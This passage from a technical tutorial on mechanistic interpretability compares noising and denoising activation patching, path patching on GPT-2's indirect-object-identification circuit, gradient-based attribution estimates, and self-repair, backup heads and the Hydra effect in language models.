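For exploring, they recommend narrow changes like the first two, which make it easier to tell what each component tracks. Narrow changes also make the results of the two directions more alike. In a thoroughly corrupted run, restoring one component is rarely enough, so denoising tends to miss components that matter, while noising almost any component tends to have an effect. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis. The experimenter then noises all components outside the circuit together and checks that the behaviour survives.

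Different rankings from two corrupted prompts may still reflect a single mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption by changing the words in the prompts while keeping the task the same. The task was to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" continues with "D". They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often tokens occur in the training data and added a control sample, making five conditions. They then extracted circuits by noising in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three extractions per condition and model gave 75 circuits.

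The circuits for different bands contained different connections, but connections specific to one band also helped on the others, so the difference in structure did not necessarily mean that the models handled rare and common tokens differently. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. As a check on their method, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the same procedure detected a difference in function as well as in structure. A practical test for a difference in function is whether the components that one set of prompts picks out also work on the other set.

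### Benchmarks in which the directions agree

One way to evaluate patching methods is to run them on networks whose workings are known in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a short human-readable program, such as one that sorts tokens or checks parentheses, directly into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check an interpretation of the transformer against the program.

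These networks differ from trained ones in that the interaction term often vanishes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it does so in 99 of 129 compiled programs. In those programs, noising and denoising give the same scores, and ignoring interactions does not make a method less accurate. A good result on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on the IOI circuit, where the head with the largest noising effect ranks 133rd under denoising. The other 30 programs are a more informative test.

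The finding may not hold in trained networks that imitate compiled ones. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 transformers trained to implement the circuits of Tracr programs, with more but smaller attention heads than the originals. It also includes a six-layer model trained on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Training can create interactions in these networks that the compiled programs lack, so an evaluator should measure the interaction term before relying on either direction alone.

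### Which structures each direction can recover

Whether to noise or denoise depends on how a later component combines its inputs. Chen and colleagues worked this out for the three simplest combinations. Both methods can recover every input when the component adds them up. Noising can also do so when the component needs all of them (AND), and denoising when any one is enough (OR). How much of the remaining structure a search finds depends on its method.

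They illustrate this with a one-layer transformer in which two heads each contribute 1 to a sum $x$, or 0 after removal. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$, a function $m$ of this sum acts as the gate:

$$m_{\text{AND}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad m_{\text{OR}}(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

In the clean run, $x = 2$, where the OR function is flat because it equals 1 for every $x \geq 1$. A method that estimates effects from gradients therefore finds a slope of zero and misses both heads. A greedy search keeps one of the two heads, because discarding the first lowers $x$ to 1, and removing the second would then change the output. A learned mask, which optimises all connections together to find a small circuit that reproduces the output, also keeps one head, because the second would enlarge the circuit without improving the match.

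In the corrupted run, $x = 0$, and the situation reverses. Now the AND function is flat, while the OR function has a slope of 1 on the way up from zero. The results for the three families of methods are:

| Direction and method | Additive inputs | AND inputs | OR inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, greedy search or learned mask | All | All | One |
| Noising, gradient estimate | All | All | None |
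| Denoising, greedy search or learned mask | All | One | All |
| Denoising, gradient estimate | All | None | All |

Finding only one input of an OR gate can be enough, depending on what the circuit is for. To reproduce the model's behaviour, a circuit needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. If removing the circuit is meant to disable the behaviour, the circuit must include every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate. A noising search can therefore return a small circuit that performs the task well, even though the model can still do the task without it.

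Chen and colleagues tested a search that adds each connection's noising and denoising effects, using GPT-2 small on IOI and two other tasks. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits found by noising alone, and the gap was largest for the gradient method. When they kept only the circuit, the combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising circuits, and both did better than the denoising circuits. They acknowledge that the similar results for combined and noising circuits make it hard to show a practical advantage for the combined search when the goal is only to reproduce the output.

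The guarantee is limited because the analysis assumes that the component where the inputs meet connects directly to the output, and that every circuit breaks down into the three gates. Real circuits contain parts that don't fit any of these gates well, such as the negative name movers.

### Choosing a direction

An experimenter with enough compute should run both noising and denoising sweeps. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a noising sweep takes 146 runs per prompt pair and a sweep in both directions takes 290, including the two unpatched runs in each case. If there is only enough compute for one direction, noising is better for finding what a behaviour depends on, including early steps whose output is useless in a corrupted run. Denoising is better for finding components that can substitute for one another and the place where the model has already assembled the information it needs.

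A component is worth following up if either effect is large, whatever its sign. Filtering by the noising score alone would drop L9H6, and filtering by the denoising score alone would drop L8H6. Averaging the two scores would keep both heads, with means of about 0.31 and 0.60, but would hide which effect is large. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the attention layer L24 ranks first by the mean of the denoising and noising scores, with a noising score near 0.56. In L24 and another top layer, L21, noising disrupts the behaviour much more than denoising restores it. The paper interprets these layers as "more necessary than sufficient", a distinction that the mean alone would not have revealed.

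That interpretation holds for the chosen prompts and scale. Some studies divide the logit difference by its range or convert it into a percentage recovered, and subtracting one effect from the other makes sense only if both use the same conversion. Calculating the interaction for each prompt pair before averaging is also better, because the spread shows whether a component interacts with the rest of the model in the same way on most prompts or in opposite ways on different ones.

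## Separate the routes from a component to the output

Comparing the two patching directions shows how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not which later components carry it. A component's output can reach the model's output directly or through later heads and MLPs that respond to it. Patching these routes separately shows what each contributes.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

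An ordinary noising effect is a total effect, because the components after the patched one can change in response. The direct effect is the drop in the outcome when the corrupted value reaches only the final output step and every later component keeps its clean output. The indirect effect is the total minus the direct effect.

Suppose that in the clean run a head adds 3 to the logit difference, a later head that reads its output subtracts 2.5, and the rest of the model adds 2. The logit difference is then 2.5. On the corrupted prompt, the first head adds nothing, so the later head subtracts nothing.

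| Patch | Logit difference | Drop from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the first head, let the later head react | $2 + 0 - 0 = 2$ | 0.5 (total) |
| Corrupt the first head, hold the later head at its clean output | $2 + 0 - 2.5 = -0.5$ | 3 (direct) |
| Corrupt only what the later head reads from the first | $2 + 3 - 0 = 5$ | −2.5 (indirect) |

A sweep of total effects would rank this head low, although it adds more to the right answer than anything else in the example. The cancelled component in the earlier toy network is the extreme case, with a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0. The last two rows sum exactly to the total only because the contributions in this example are additive. In a real network they may not be, and defining the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect then puts the whole discrepancy into the indirect effect.

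The direct effect is cheap to read because the logit difference corresponds to a direction in the final stream. Let $u$ be the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", adjusted for the fixed linear parts of the final LayerNorm, and let $\sigma$ be the divisor in the clean run. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{u \cdot (h - h')}{\sigma},$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the component's clean and corrupted outputs at the last position. Two cached runs are enough to compute this for every component. Projecting $h$ alone is also common, but it compares the component with zero instead of with its corrupted value.

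Wang and colleagues projected the outputs of the name movers onto the unembedding vectors of the two names. The more a head attended to a name, the larger its output's projection onto that name's vector, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. They left out the final LayerNorm, so the projections are not in units of logits. They also tried approximating the LayerNorm, which was complicated and gave similar correlations.

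An experimenter can also swap the component's output just before the final normalisation and recompute only what follows. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) did this in the denoising direction with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. Poonia and Jain told the model to answer multiple-choice questions as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student", and picked questions that it answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under another. Patching the early MLP layers had a consistently high total effect, but only MLP layers near the end of the network had any direct effect.

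The architecture explains much of this result. Patching the first MLP layer at the position of the persona word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position. A vector at that position can influence the answer only if an attention head moves information from there to the last position, so its direct effect is zero. *AtP* points out that this holds for every component at a non-final position. Ranking components by direct effect therefore identifies those that write the answer but misses those that influence it only through later components.

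### Path patching as an algorithm

To look inside the indirect effect, an experimenter has to isolate what one component sends to another. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. It needs a sender, such as L7H3, and a receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. In the noising direction, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and cache all activations.
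2. Run the clean prompt again. Give the sender its corrupted output and hold every other attention head at its clean output. Let the MLPs and LayerNorms recompute.
3. Record the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched clean run, and average over many prompt pairs (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

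Freezing the other heads in step 2 prevents the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. The fresh run in step 4 prevents the change from reaching the output by any route that avoids the receiver. If the receiver is the final stream, the procedure measures a direct effect, and the run in step 2 is enough to measure it.

### Frozen or recomputed

The routes that the score covers depend on whether the MLPs are frozen or recomputed in step 2. The MLPs of layers 7 and 8 lie between L7H3 and the queries of L9H9. If both are recomputed, the patch covers four routes: one directly through the residual stream, one through each MLP alone, and one through both in turn. If both are frozen, it covers only the direct route.

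For the same reason, two measurements of the same head's direct effect can differ. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the direct effect of L9H9 includes how the MLPs in layers 9, 10 and 11 respond to the head, while the projection formula excludes those responses. Recomputing the MLPs makes sense for finding which heads influence one another. It is less suitable before comparing two heads' weights, because those weights describe only the route that bypasses the MLPs.

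LayerNorm raises a similar issue. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 6 along the answer direction, 2 of which comes from the sender, and LayerNorm divides by 2, so the logit difference is 3. If we remove the sender's 2 and freeze the divisor, the logit difference becomes $4/2 = 2$, a drop of 1. But the sender's vector also contributed to the spread that the divisor measures. If removing it lowers the divisor to 1.6, the logit difference becomes $4/1.6 = 2.5$, a drop of only 0.5. Recomputing the divisor shows what the model would do without the sender, while freezing it isolates what the sender supplied. A reported path effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how both the MLPs and the normalisation were treated.

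### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues began with the final stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Corrupting what L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 send lowered the logit difference, so they called these heads name movers. Corrupting what L10H7 and L11H10 send raised it, so they called these negative name movers.

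This result explains a puzzling score from the two-direction sweep. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising all of L9H6 improves the answer by 0.473 logits on average, but here noising only its direct route to the output makes the answer worse. The routes from L9H6 through later heads must therefore have a negative effect that is larger than its positive direct effect. Path patching doesn't show whether those later heads are compensating for the loss, so that needs a separate test.

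The S-inhibition heads stood out only after this first search, when Wang and colleagues took the name movers as receivers. The team patched the routes into the name movers' queries at the last position. They set aside the values because the name movers seemed to copy whatever they attend to, and the keys because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. Patching the route to the queries lowered the logit difference for four heads: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10.

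Ignoring the keys and values misses little of these four heads' effect. The heads act at the last position, and in GPT-2 a position cannot influence earlier ones, so their output cannot change the keys or values at the two names, though it can change how strongly the name movers attend to each name.

The attention weights confirm this. On ordinary IOI sentences, the name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues patched the query route from all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore matter because they affect where other heads attend, which projecting their outputs onto the answer direction would not reveal.

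In the experiment described earlier, reversing both signals in the four heads' outputs moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. Replacing just the name signal with one unrelated to the sentence lowered it only to 2.45.

These are total effects of the four heads together, not effects of the query route alone. Wang and colleagues chose ordinary patching here because the name movers, backup heads and negative heads in later layers respond to those in earlier ones. Path patching misses some of these responses because it holds the layer 9 heads at their clean outputs when it records the query of L10H0. However, the two signals accounted for the whole average difference in the name movers' attention to the two names, so most of the effect probably goes through the queries.

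The search then continued with the S-inhibition heads as receivers. Earlier heads had no significant effect through the S-inhibition heads' queries. The strongest routes went through their values at the second "John", where L0H1, L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9 all raised the logit difference. Through the keys, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 also raised it, but L0H1 and L3H0 lowered it. These two duplicate-token heads therefore help the right answer through the values and hurt it through the keys, and an ordinary patch combines both effects in a single score.

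Path patching shows that a route matters but not what information it carries, so Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads from prompts in which only one property had changed. Changing the position signal produced at least 88% of the drop they had obtained from the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8%. The position signal therefore comes almost entirely from the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the name signal must arrive mainly by another route. The position signal also seems to be relative, because patching the S-inhibition heads from sentences with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two mentions of the subject, only changed the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.57.

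Using the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John" as the receiver in one more step revealed the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11. The longest chain in the circuit therefore runs from the previous-token heads to the induction heads' keys, the S-inhibition heads' values, the name movers' queries and then the output.

Once a receiver is known, its behaviour can replace the logit difference as the outcome. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring the name mover's attention to the indirect object to find which components control that attention. Poonia and Jain made a similar measurement in Llama, where several heads attended strongly to words such as "Asian" or "white" in the persona. This attention dropped when the MLPs received activations from a persona such as "good student". An internal outcome like this is closer to the route under study, but it doesn't show whether the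 change in attention affects the answer.

### Mediation and amplification

Suppose A affects the output and C reads A. A may act entirely through C, which Heimersheim and Nanda call mediation. Or A may act directly while C boosts or dampens the signal, which they call amplification or calibration. In the table, A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Wiring | Noising A | Noising A with C held at its clean value |
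|---|---|---|
| Mediation: $C = 2A$, $Y = C$ | 2 | 0 |
| Amplification: $C = A$, $Y = A + C$ | 2 | 1 |

Denoising A also gives 2 in both cases. Patching C would distinguish the two formulas, since C would score 2 in the first and 1 in the second, but only because no other component carries A's effect. If C and an unknown component D each passed on half of A's effect, C would also score 1, even though A had no direct effect. Holding C fixed would not rule this out, because the remaining effect of 1 could come through D. Patching only the direct route from A to the output would distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through D.

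Disabling C stops A's influence completely if C mediates it, but only reduces it if C amplifies it. The S-inhibition heads are an example of mediation, since their effect on the output depends on the name movers. L9H6 has a large direct effect that later heads more than offset, so it is closer to calibration.

Routes can also be denoised, which finds a set of connections that cuts across the circuit rather than the complete set that noising finds. For their hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" model, Heimersheim and Nanda note that restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to recover the answer. When noising, the connection from the head to the neuron must stay clean as well.

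### How many routes, and which to keep

Searching every route is impossible even in GPT-2 small. The model has 9,504 pairs of heads in which the sender sits in an earlier layer, and each receiver has three inputs, which makes a still manageable 28,512 connections between heads. But a route from a head in layer 0 to the output can pass through any one of twelve heads, or none, in each of the eleven later layers. That gives about 1.8 trillion routes, not counting those through MLPs.

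Working backwards avoids most of this, since the experimenter tests only senders to receivers they have already found. But if they miss a head that affects the output in the first step, they also miss every earlier head that acts only through it. A sender with a small effect on each of many receivers may also never pass the threshold for any of them, even if its total effect is large.

A route's score also depends on what the corrupted prompt changes, so a low score shows only that the route is weak for that change. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Mary" with "Alice", the repeated name and its position are the same in both prompts. The S-inhibition heads should then send almost the same information to the name movers, and the query route should score close to zero, although the model still depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda list this kind of prompt as a way of finding where the model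 represents the names themselves. It would highlight the values that the name movers copy.

Automated searches add thresholds to these choices. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, used a version of path patching that starts at the logits and repeats the search for each head it finds. For a given receiver, let $x$ be the effect of one sender, and $\bar{x}$ and $s$ the mean and standard deviation over all candidate senders. The sender enters the circuit if

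$$|x| - |\bar{x}| > K s,$$

with a slightly stricter $K$ for senders in early layers. If no effect for that receiver exceeds a minimum $\varepsilon$, the search adds no senders at all.

These two settings largely determine the result. The table shows how many of GPT-2 small's 144 heads the search included for IOI. The number in brackets is the percentage of the logit difference that remained when all other heads got corrupted values.

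| | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K = 1$ | 115 (114%) | 34 (113%) | 23 (94%) |
| $K = 1.5$ | 112 (112%) | 31 (110%) | 19 (53%) |
| $K = 2$ | 46 (111%) | 25 (105%) | 18 (41%) |
| $K = 2.5$ | 27 (106%) | 21 (97%) | 13 (27%) |

The same model on the same task thus yields a circuit of anywhere from 13 to 115 heads. Performance narrows the choice somewhat, since the circuits with fewer than 20 heads are clearly incomplete, but it doesn't single out one circuit. The circuits with 21 and 115 heads both perform well, and a score above 100% can mean that the circuit leaves out heads that lower the right answer's score. Andersen and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that scored at least 75%, which has 21 heads. It shares 14 of them with a 15-head circuit found by manual path patching, so those 14 are better supported than the exact choice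 of which other heads to include.

Andersen and colleagues also developed Accelerated Path Patching, which saves computation by discarding heads before the search begins. It scores each head by its weights and activations, once for the clean prompts and once for the difference between clean and corrupted prompts, and keeps any head that does well on either score. On average, this removed 56% of the heads, and the whole procedure required 60% to 93% less computation than the full search.

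The losses varied. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the accelerated search found 18 of the 21 heads in the full search's circuit, plus one other, but performance fell from 97% to 82%. In GPT-2 large, it found only 92 of the full search's 193 heads, and performance fell from 93% to 68%. The first stage doesn't measure causal effects, so it can discard a head with modest activations before anyone patches it, even if the head has an important route. The method is useful for narrowing a search in a large model, but a head's absence from the result is weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

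### When gradient estimates miss a component

Even patching every component once can be too expensive. *AtP* counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate,

$$\text{noising effect} \approx (h - h')^{\top} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h},$$

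with the gradient taken in the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for all components at once. An experimenter can then patch the highest-ranked components properly, which exposes those that the estimate overrated. Components that it wrongly placed near zero are a bigger problem, because nobody checks them.

One cause is cancellation between routes. The gradient is a sum over all routes, with one term for every set of later layers the signal can pass through. In the first example of this section, the head had a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of −2.5. If the linear approximation gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a fifth, giving −3, the estimated total effect is 0 instead of 0.5. The same error would hardly matter if the head had only one of these routes.

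*AtP* addresses this with GradDrop, which computes the gradient once for each layer, blocking the routes through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the later head's layer leaves the direct effect of 3, and blocking any other layer still gives 0. In a model with twelve layers, GradDrop divides the sum by eleven, which gives about 0.27. This is not an accurate estimate of the total effect, but it can move the head high enough in the ranking that someone patches it. One of the missed neurons that GradDrop recovered in the model Pythia-12B had no direct effect. If cancellation hid it, the opposing effects must have come from different indirect routes.

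The other cause is saturated attention. A softmax is almost flat where one position already has nearly all the weight, so its slope there poorly predicts the effect of a large change. Suppose a patch to a single key lowers its attention score, relative to the rest, from 6 to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. The slope at the starting point is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate predicts a fall of 0.02, but the true fall is 0.88.

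For patches to queries and keys, *AtP* therefore recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it:

$$\text{noising effect} \approx (a - a_{\text{patched}})^{\top} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the vector of attention weights. For all queries and keys together, this costs less than two extra forward passes. On a prompt pair about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

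The correction applies only to the query or key that the experimenter patches. The estimate for the output of an earlier head, such as L7H3, still uses the slope of every softmax that the effect passes through. A head that acts by redirecting a later head's attention, as the S-inhibition heads do, can therefore still score too low if that attention is saturated. The experimenter can guard against this by also estimating the effect of the later head's query, or by patching the route itself.

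*AtP* recommends both corrections for a single prompt pair. Averaging over a set of prompts makes accidental cancellation less likely, so for that case the paper recommends only the attention correction for attention components and the plain estimate for neurons. To check for effects the ranking missed, it describes patching random subsets of the low-ranked components and using the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest missed effect. These recommendations are based on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and a small set of prompts, and the study did not compare its rankings with circuits researchers had found by hand.

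Both corrections are meant to reproduce the ranking from ordinary single-component patching. If the effects along a component's routes actually cancel, ordinary patching also gives the component a score near zero, so the final check would discard it even if GradDrop had moved it to the top. The experimenter has to patch such a component's routes separately.

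## Test whether later components compensate

Path patching did not explain why noising L9H6 improves GPT-2 small's answer. The later heads whose response outweighs L9H6's direct contribution may be compensating for the missing signal, a behavior researchers call self-repair.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the actual change in the output after an ablation with the change that would follow if nothing later reacted. With $\Delta$ for the ablated run minus the intact run,

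$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta(\text{direct effect of the ablated head}).$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text removes the 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The head's total effect is 0.2, its direct effect is 0.5 and its indirect effect through later components is −0.3, so self-repair is the indirect effect with its sign reversed.

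The sign of the result means little without the sign of the direct effect:

| Direct effect | Drop in the score | Self-repair | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No reaction, or reactions that cancel |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | Overcompensation; the ablation improves the answer |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | Later components do worse |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a head that lowers the score |

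Rushing and Nanda call the fourth case downstream breakage. The later components may be working normally but lack information that the head usually supplies. The S-inhibition head L8H6 has a noising effect of 1.2 and little direct effect, so the formula gives it a self-repair of about −1.2. This value only reflects the head's normal effect through the name movers. The measure therefore suits heads that write the answer directly. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that they studied only the repair of direct effects.

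To locate the repair, an experimenter records the direct effect of every later head and MLP in both runs. The changes in these effects, plus a remainder due to the final LayerNorm, add up to the total repair. This breakdown can reveal repair and breakage that offset each other, such as one later head gaining 0.4 while another loses 0.1. It doesn't show why a component changed, because the component may be reacting to a change in an earlier one. Pinning a suspected compensator at its clean output tests how much of the repair depends on it. In the example, if that component does all the repair, pinning it increases the drop from 0.2 to 0.5.

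### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case came from the IOI circuit in 2022. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the backup heads took over some of the copying, and the negative name movers lowered the right name's score less than before. The team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so could favor spare capacity.

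McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured the score of the token that the intact model ranked first. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered this score by less than the layer's direct effect. We might expect a drop at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

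McGrath and colleagues then compared each later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more while the other attention layers hardly changed, which they named the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest around the middle of the network, where the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

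When earlier layers were ablated, most of the later components' response came from attention. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of it came from MLPs subtracting less, so the name "Hydra effect" fits that layer poorly. Compensation was also most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and the later response explained 92% of the variance across prompts.

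McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a toy model. A component has the value $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and the outcome is $y = x + f$. In the erasure version, $f = -x$, so $y$ is 0 with or without the component. In the self-repair version, $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ changes, so $y$ stays at $u$. Ablating the component doesn't change $y$ in either version, although its contribution is normally erased in the first and used in the second.

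The straight line across prompts doesn't show which kind of response occurs. In the self-repair version, a prompt with twice the $u$ gets twice the compensation, so a response that switches on also produces a straight line across prompts. To detect the switch, an experimenter has to keep the prompt fixed and change the component gradually.

### What LayerNorm and neurons explain

Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary training text rather than factual prompts. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, then repeated the measurement in other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each had its greatest direct effect. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the direct effect. Some heads with sizeable direct effects showed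 no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the output.

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In that model, attention and the MLP in the same layer run in parallel, so nothing comes after a last-layer head except the final LayerNorm and the unembedding. If $S$ and $S'$ are the LayerNorm's divisors before and after the ablation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta(\text{direct effect}).$$

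An ablation often makes the final stream shorter, which lowers the divisor and amplifies everything left in the stream. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor produces a self-repair of 0.29 without any later head or neuron changing its output.

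The logit difference is less sensitive to this effect because the amplification applies to the difference, not the full logit. For a head that contributes 0.5 to the average IOI logit difference of 3.56, the same 2% change gives a self-repair of only 0.06.

How often the LayerNorm divisor falls also depends on the kind of ablation. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, it fell on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Averaged over many layers, the repair due to LayerNorm was about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also describe this as about 30% of self-repair, which is a different fraction, and they capped each token's value between 0 and 100% because the ratios were erratic. They take the figure as a sign that LayerNorm's contribution is substantial, not as a precise estimate. Freezing the divisor removes this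 part of the repair.

The second mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified is the cancellation described earlier, carried out by neurons. A neuron erases part of what an earlier head wrote by subtracting it, and erases less once an ablation removes the head's output. They call this anti-erasure.

A few neurons could account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the direct effect of L30H8 in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible varied from token to token. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron in the last layer was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Picking the strongest neurons separately for each token also exaggerates their share, because many other neurons make small changes in both directions that largely cancel out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear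 mechanism.

### A switch or a standing gain

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a rival account from October 2026, proposes a single explanation for much of this. A compensating component may respond to the earlier component all the time, contributing less when that component's signal is strong and more when it is weak. Ablation weakens the signal, so the compensating component contributes more without having to detect a loss and switch on.

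An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish these possibilities because it compares only two states. The paper therefore varies the signal continuously. Let $a$ be the earlier component's activation on a prompt, $a'$ its activation on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and $m$ their midpoint. The dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

A dose of +1 sets the activation to its clean value, −1 sets it to the value from the other prompt, as in ordinary noising, and 0 sets it to the midpoint between them. If $a = 5$ and $a' = 1$, doses of +1, 0 and −1 set the activation to 5, 3 and 1.

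Other ablations also correspond to doses on this scale, but the experimenter does not choose the dose. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −1.5, which is stronger than full noising. Mean ablation has a dose close to 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but the dose can be extreme for a pair whose two activations are close together. Resample ablation with prompts from the same balanced task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the sampled prompt's answer. Unequal doses could therefore explain some of the noise in earlier measurements.

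At each dose, the experimenter measures the contribution of a later component $r$ by replacing its activation with the value from the other prompt and recording the drop in the outcome. The earlier component is held at the corresponding dose in that other run as well. The proposed law is

$$\text{contribution}_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The own part is what $r$ contributes at the midpoint, and the gain $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its contribution changes with the dose. We call $r$ a counterweight if the gain is negative, because it offsets part of the earlier component's signal, and a relay if the gain is positive, because it passes the signal on.

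The invented example below shows why intermediate doses matter. A contributes $\lambda$ directly, and C either has a gain of −0.7 or switches on when the dose falls below 0.

| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's direct contribution | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C, standing gain | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| Outcome with standing gain | 1 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
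| C, switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Outcome with switch | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Noising A fully lowers the outcome by 0.6 in both cases, although A's direct effect is 2. The cases differ at intermediate doses, where the outcome follows a straight line with the standing gain and a step with the switch. With the switch, removing the signal entirely (dose 0) lowers the outcome even more than reversing it does.

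C also contributes nothing in the clean run in either case. A backup head that looks inactive can therefore still have a standing gain, if the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on the earlier component happens to cancel its response to that component. A counterweight can contribute positively in the clean run, as long as it would contribute more with a weaker signal. A component with negative gain opposes the earlier component's signal, but it doesn't necessarily oppose the right answer.

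### Results in four larger models

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether a statement was true or false. The outcome was the average score of words for the right verdict minus the average score of words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect. The researchers varied the dose of these core neurons and measured how the contributions of later directions changed, where a direction is a neuron's output or a similar fixed vector that a component can write.

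Of 81 later directions, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Seven of the remaining 13 had gains near zero, and the other six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. One Mistral neuron illustrates the law. Its fitted contribution was about −0.8 at the clean dose, −0.4 at the midpoint and 0 after full noising. It reduced support for the right verdict in the intact model and stopped doing so when the core's signal reversed.

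The researchers fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested it on +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in these held-out measurements ($R^2$), depending on the model, with a median error of 9% of a direction's range. This is good evidence against a sharp switch at the same dose on every prompt, but it doesn't show that the relation is exactly straight. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error relative to the uncertainty, although the added curvature barely changed the gains.

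The held-out test also used averages over hundreds of prompt pairs. If a component switched on abruptly, but at different doses for different prompts, the average could still change gradually with dose. Fitting each prompt separately would be a stronger test of the claim that no component switches.

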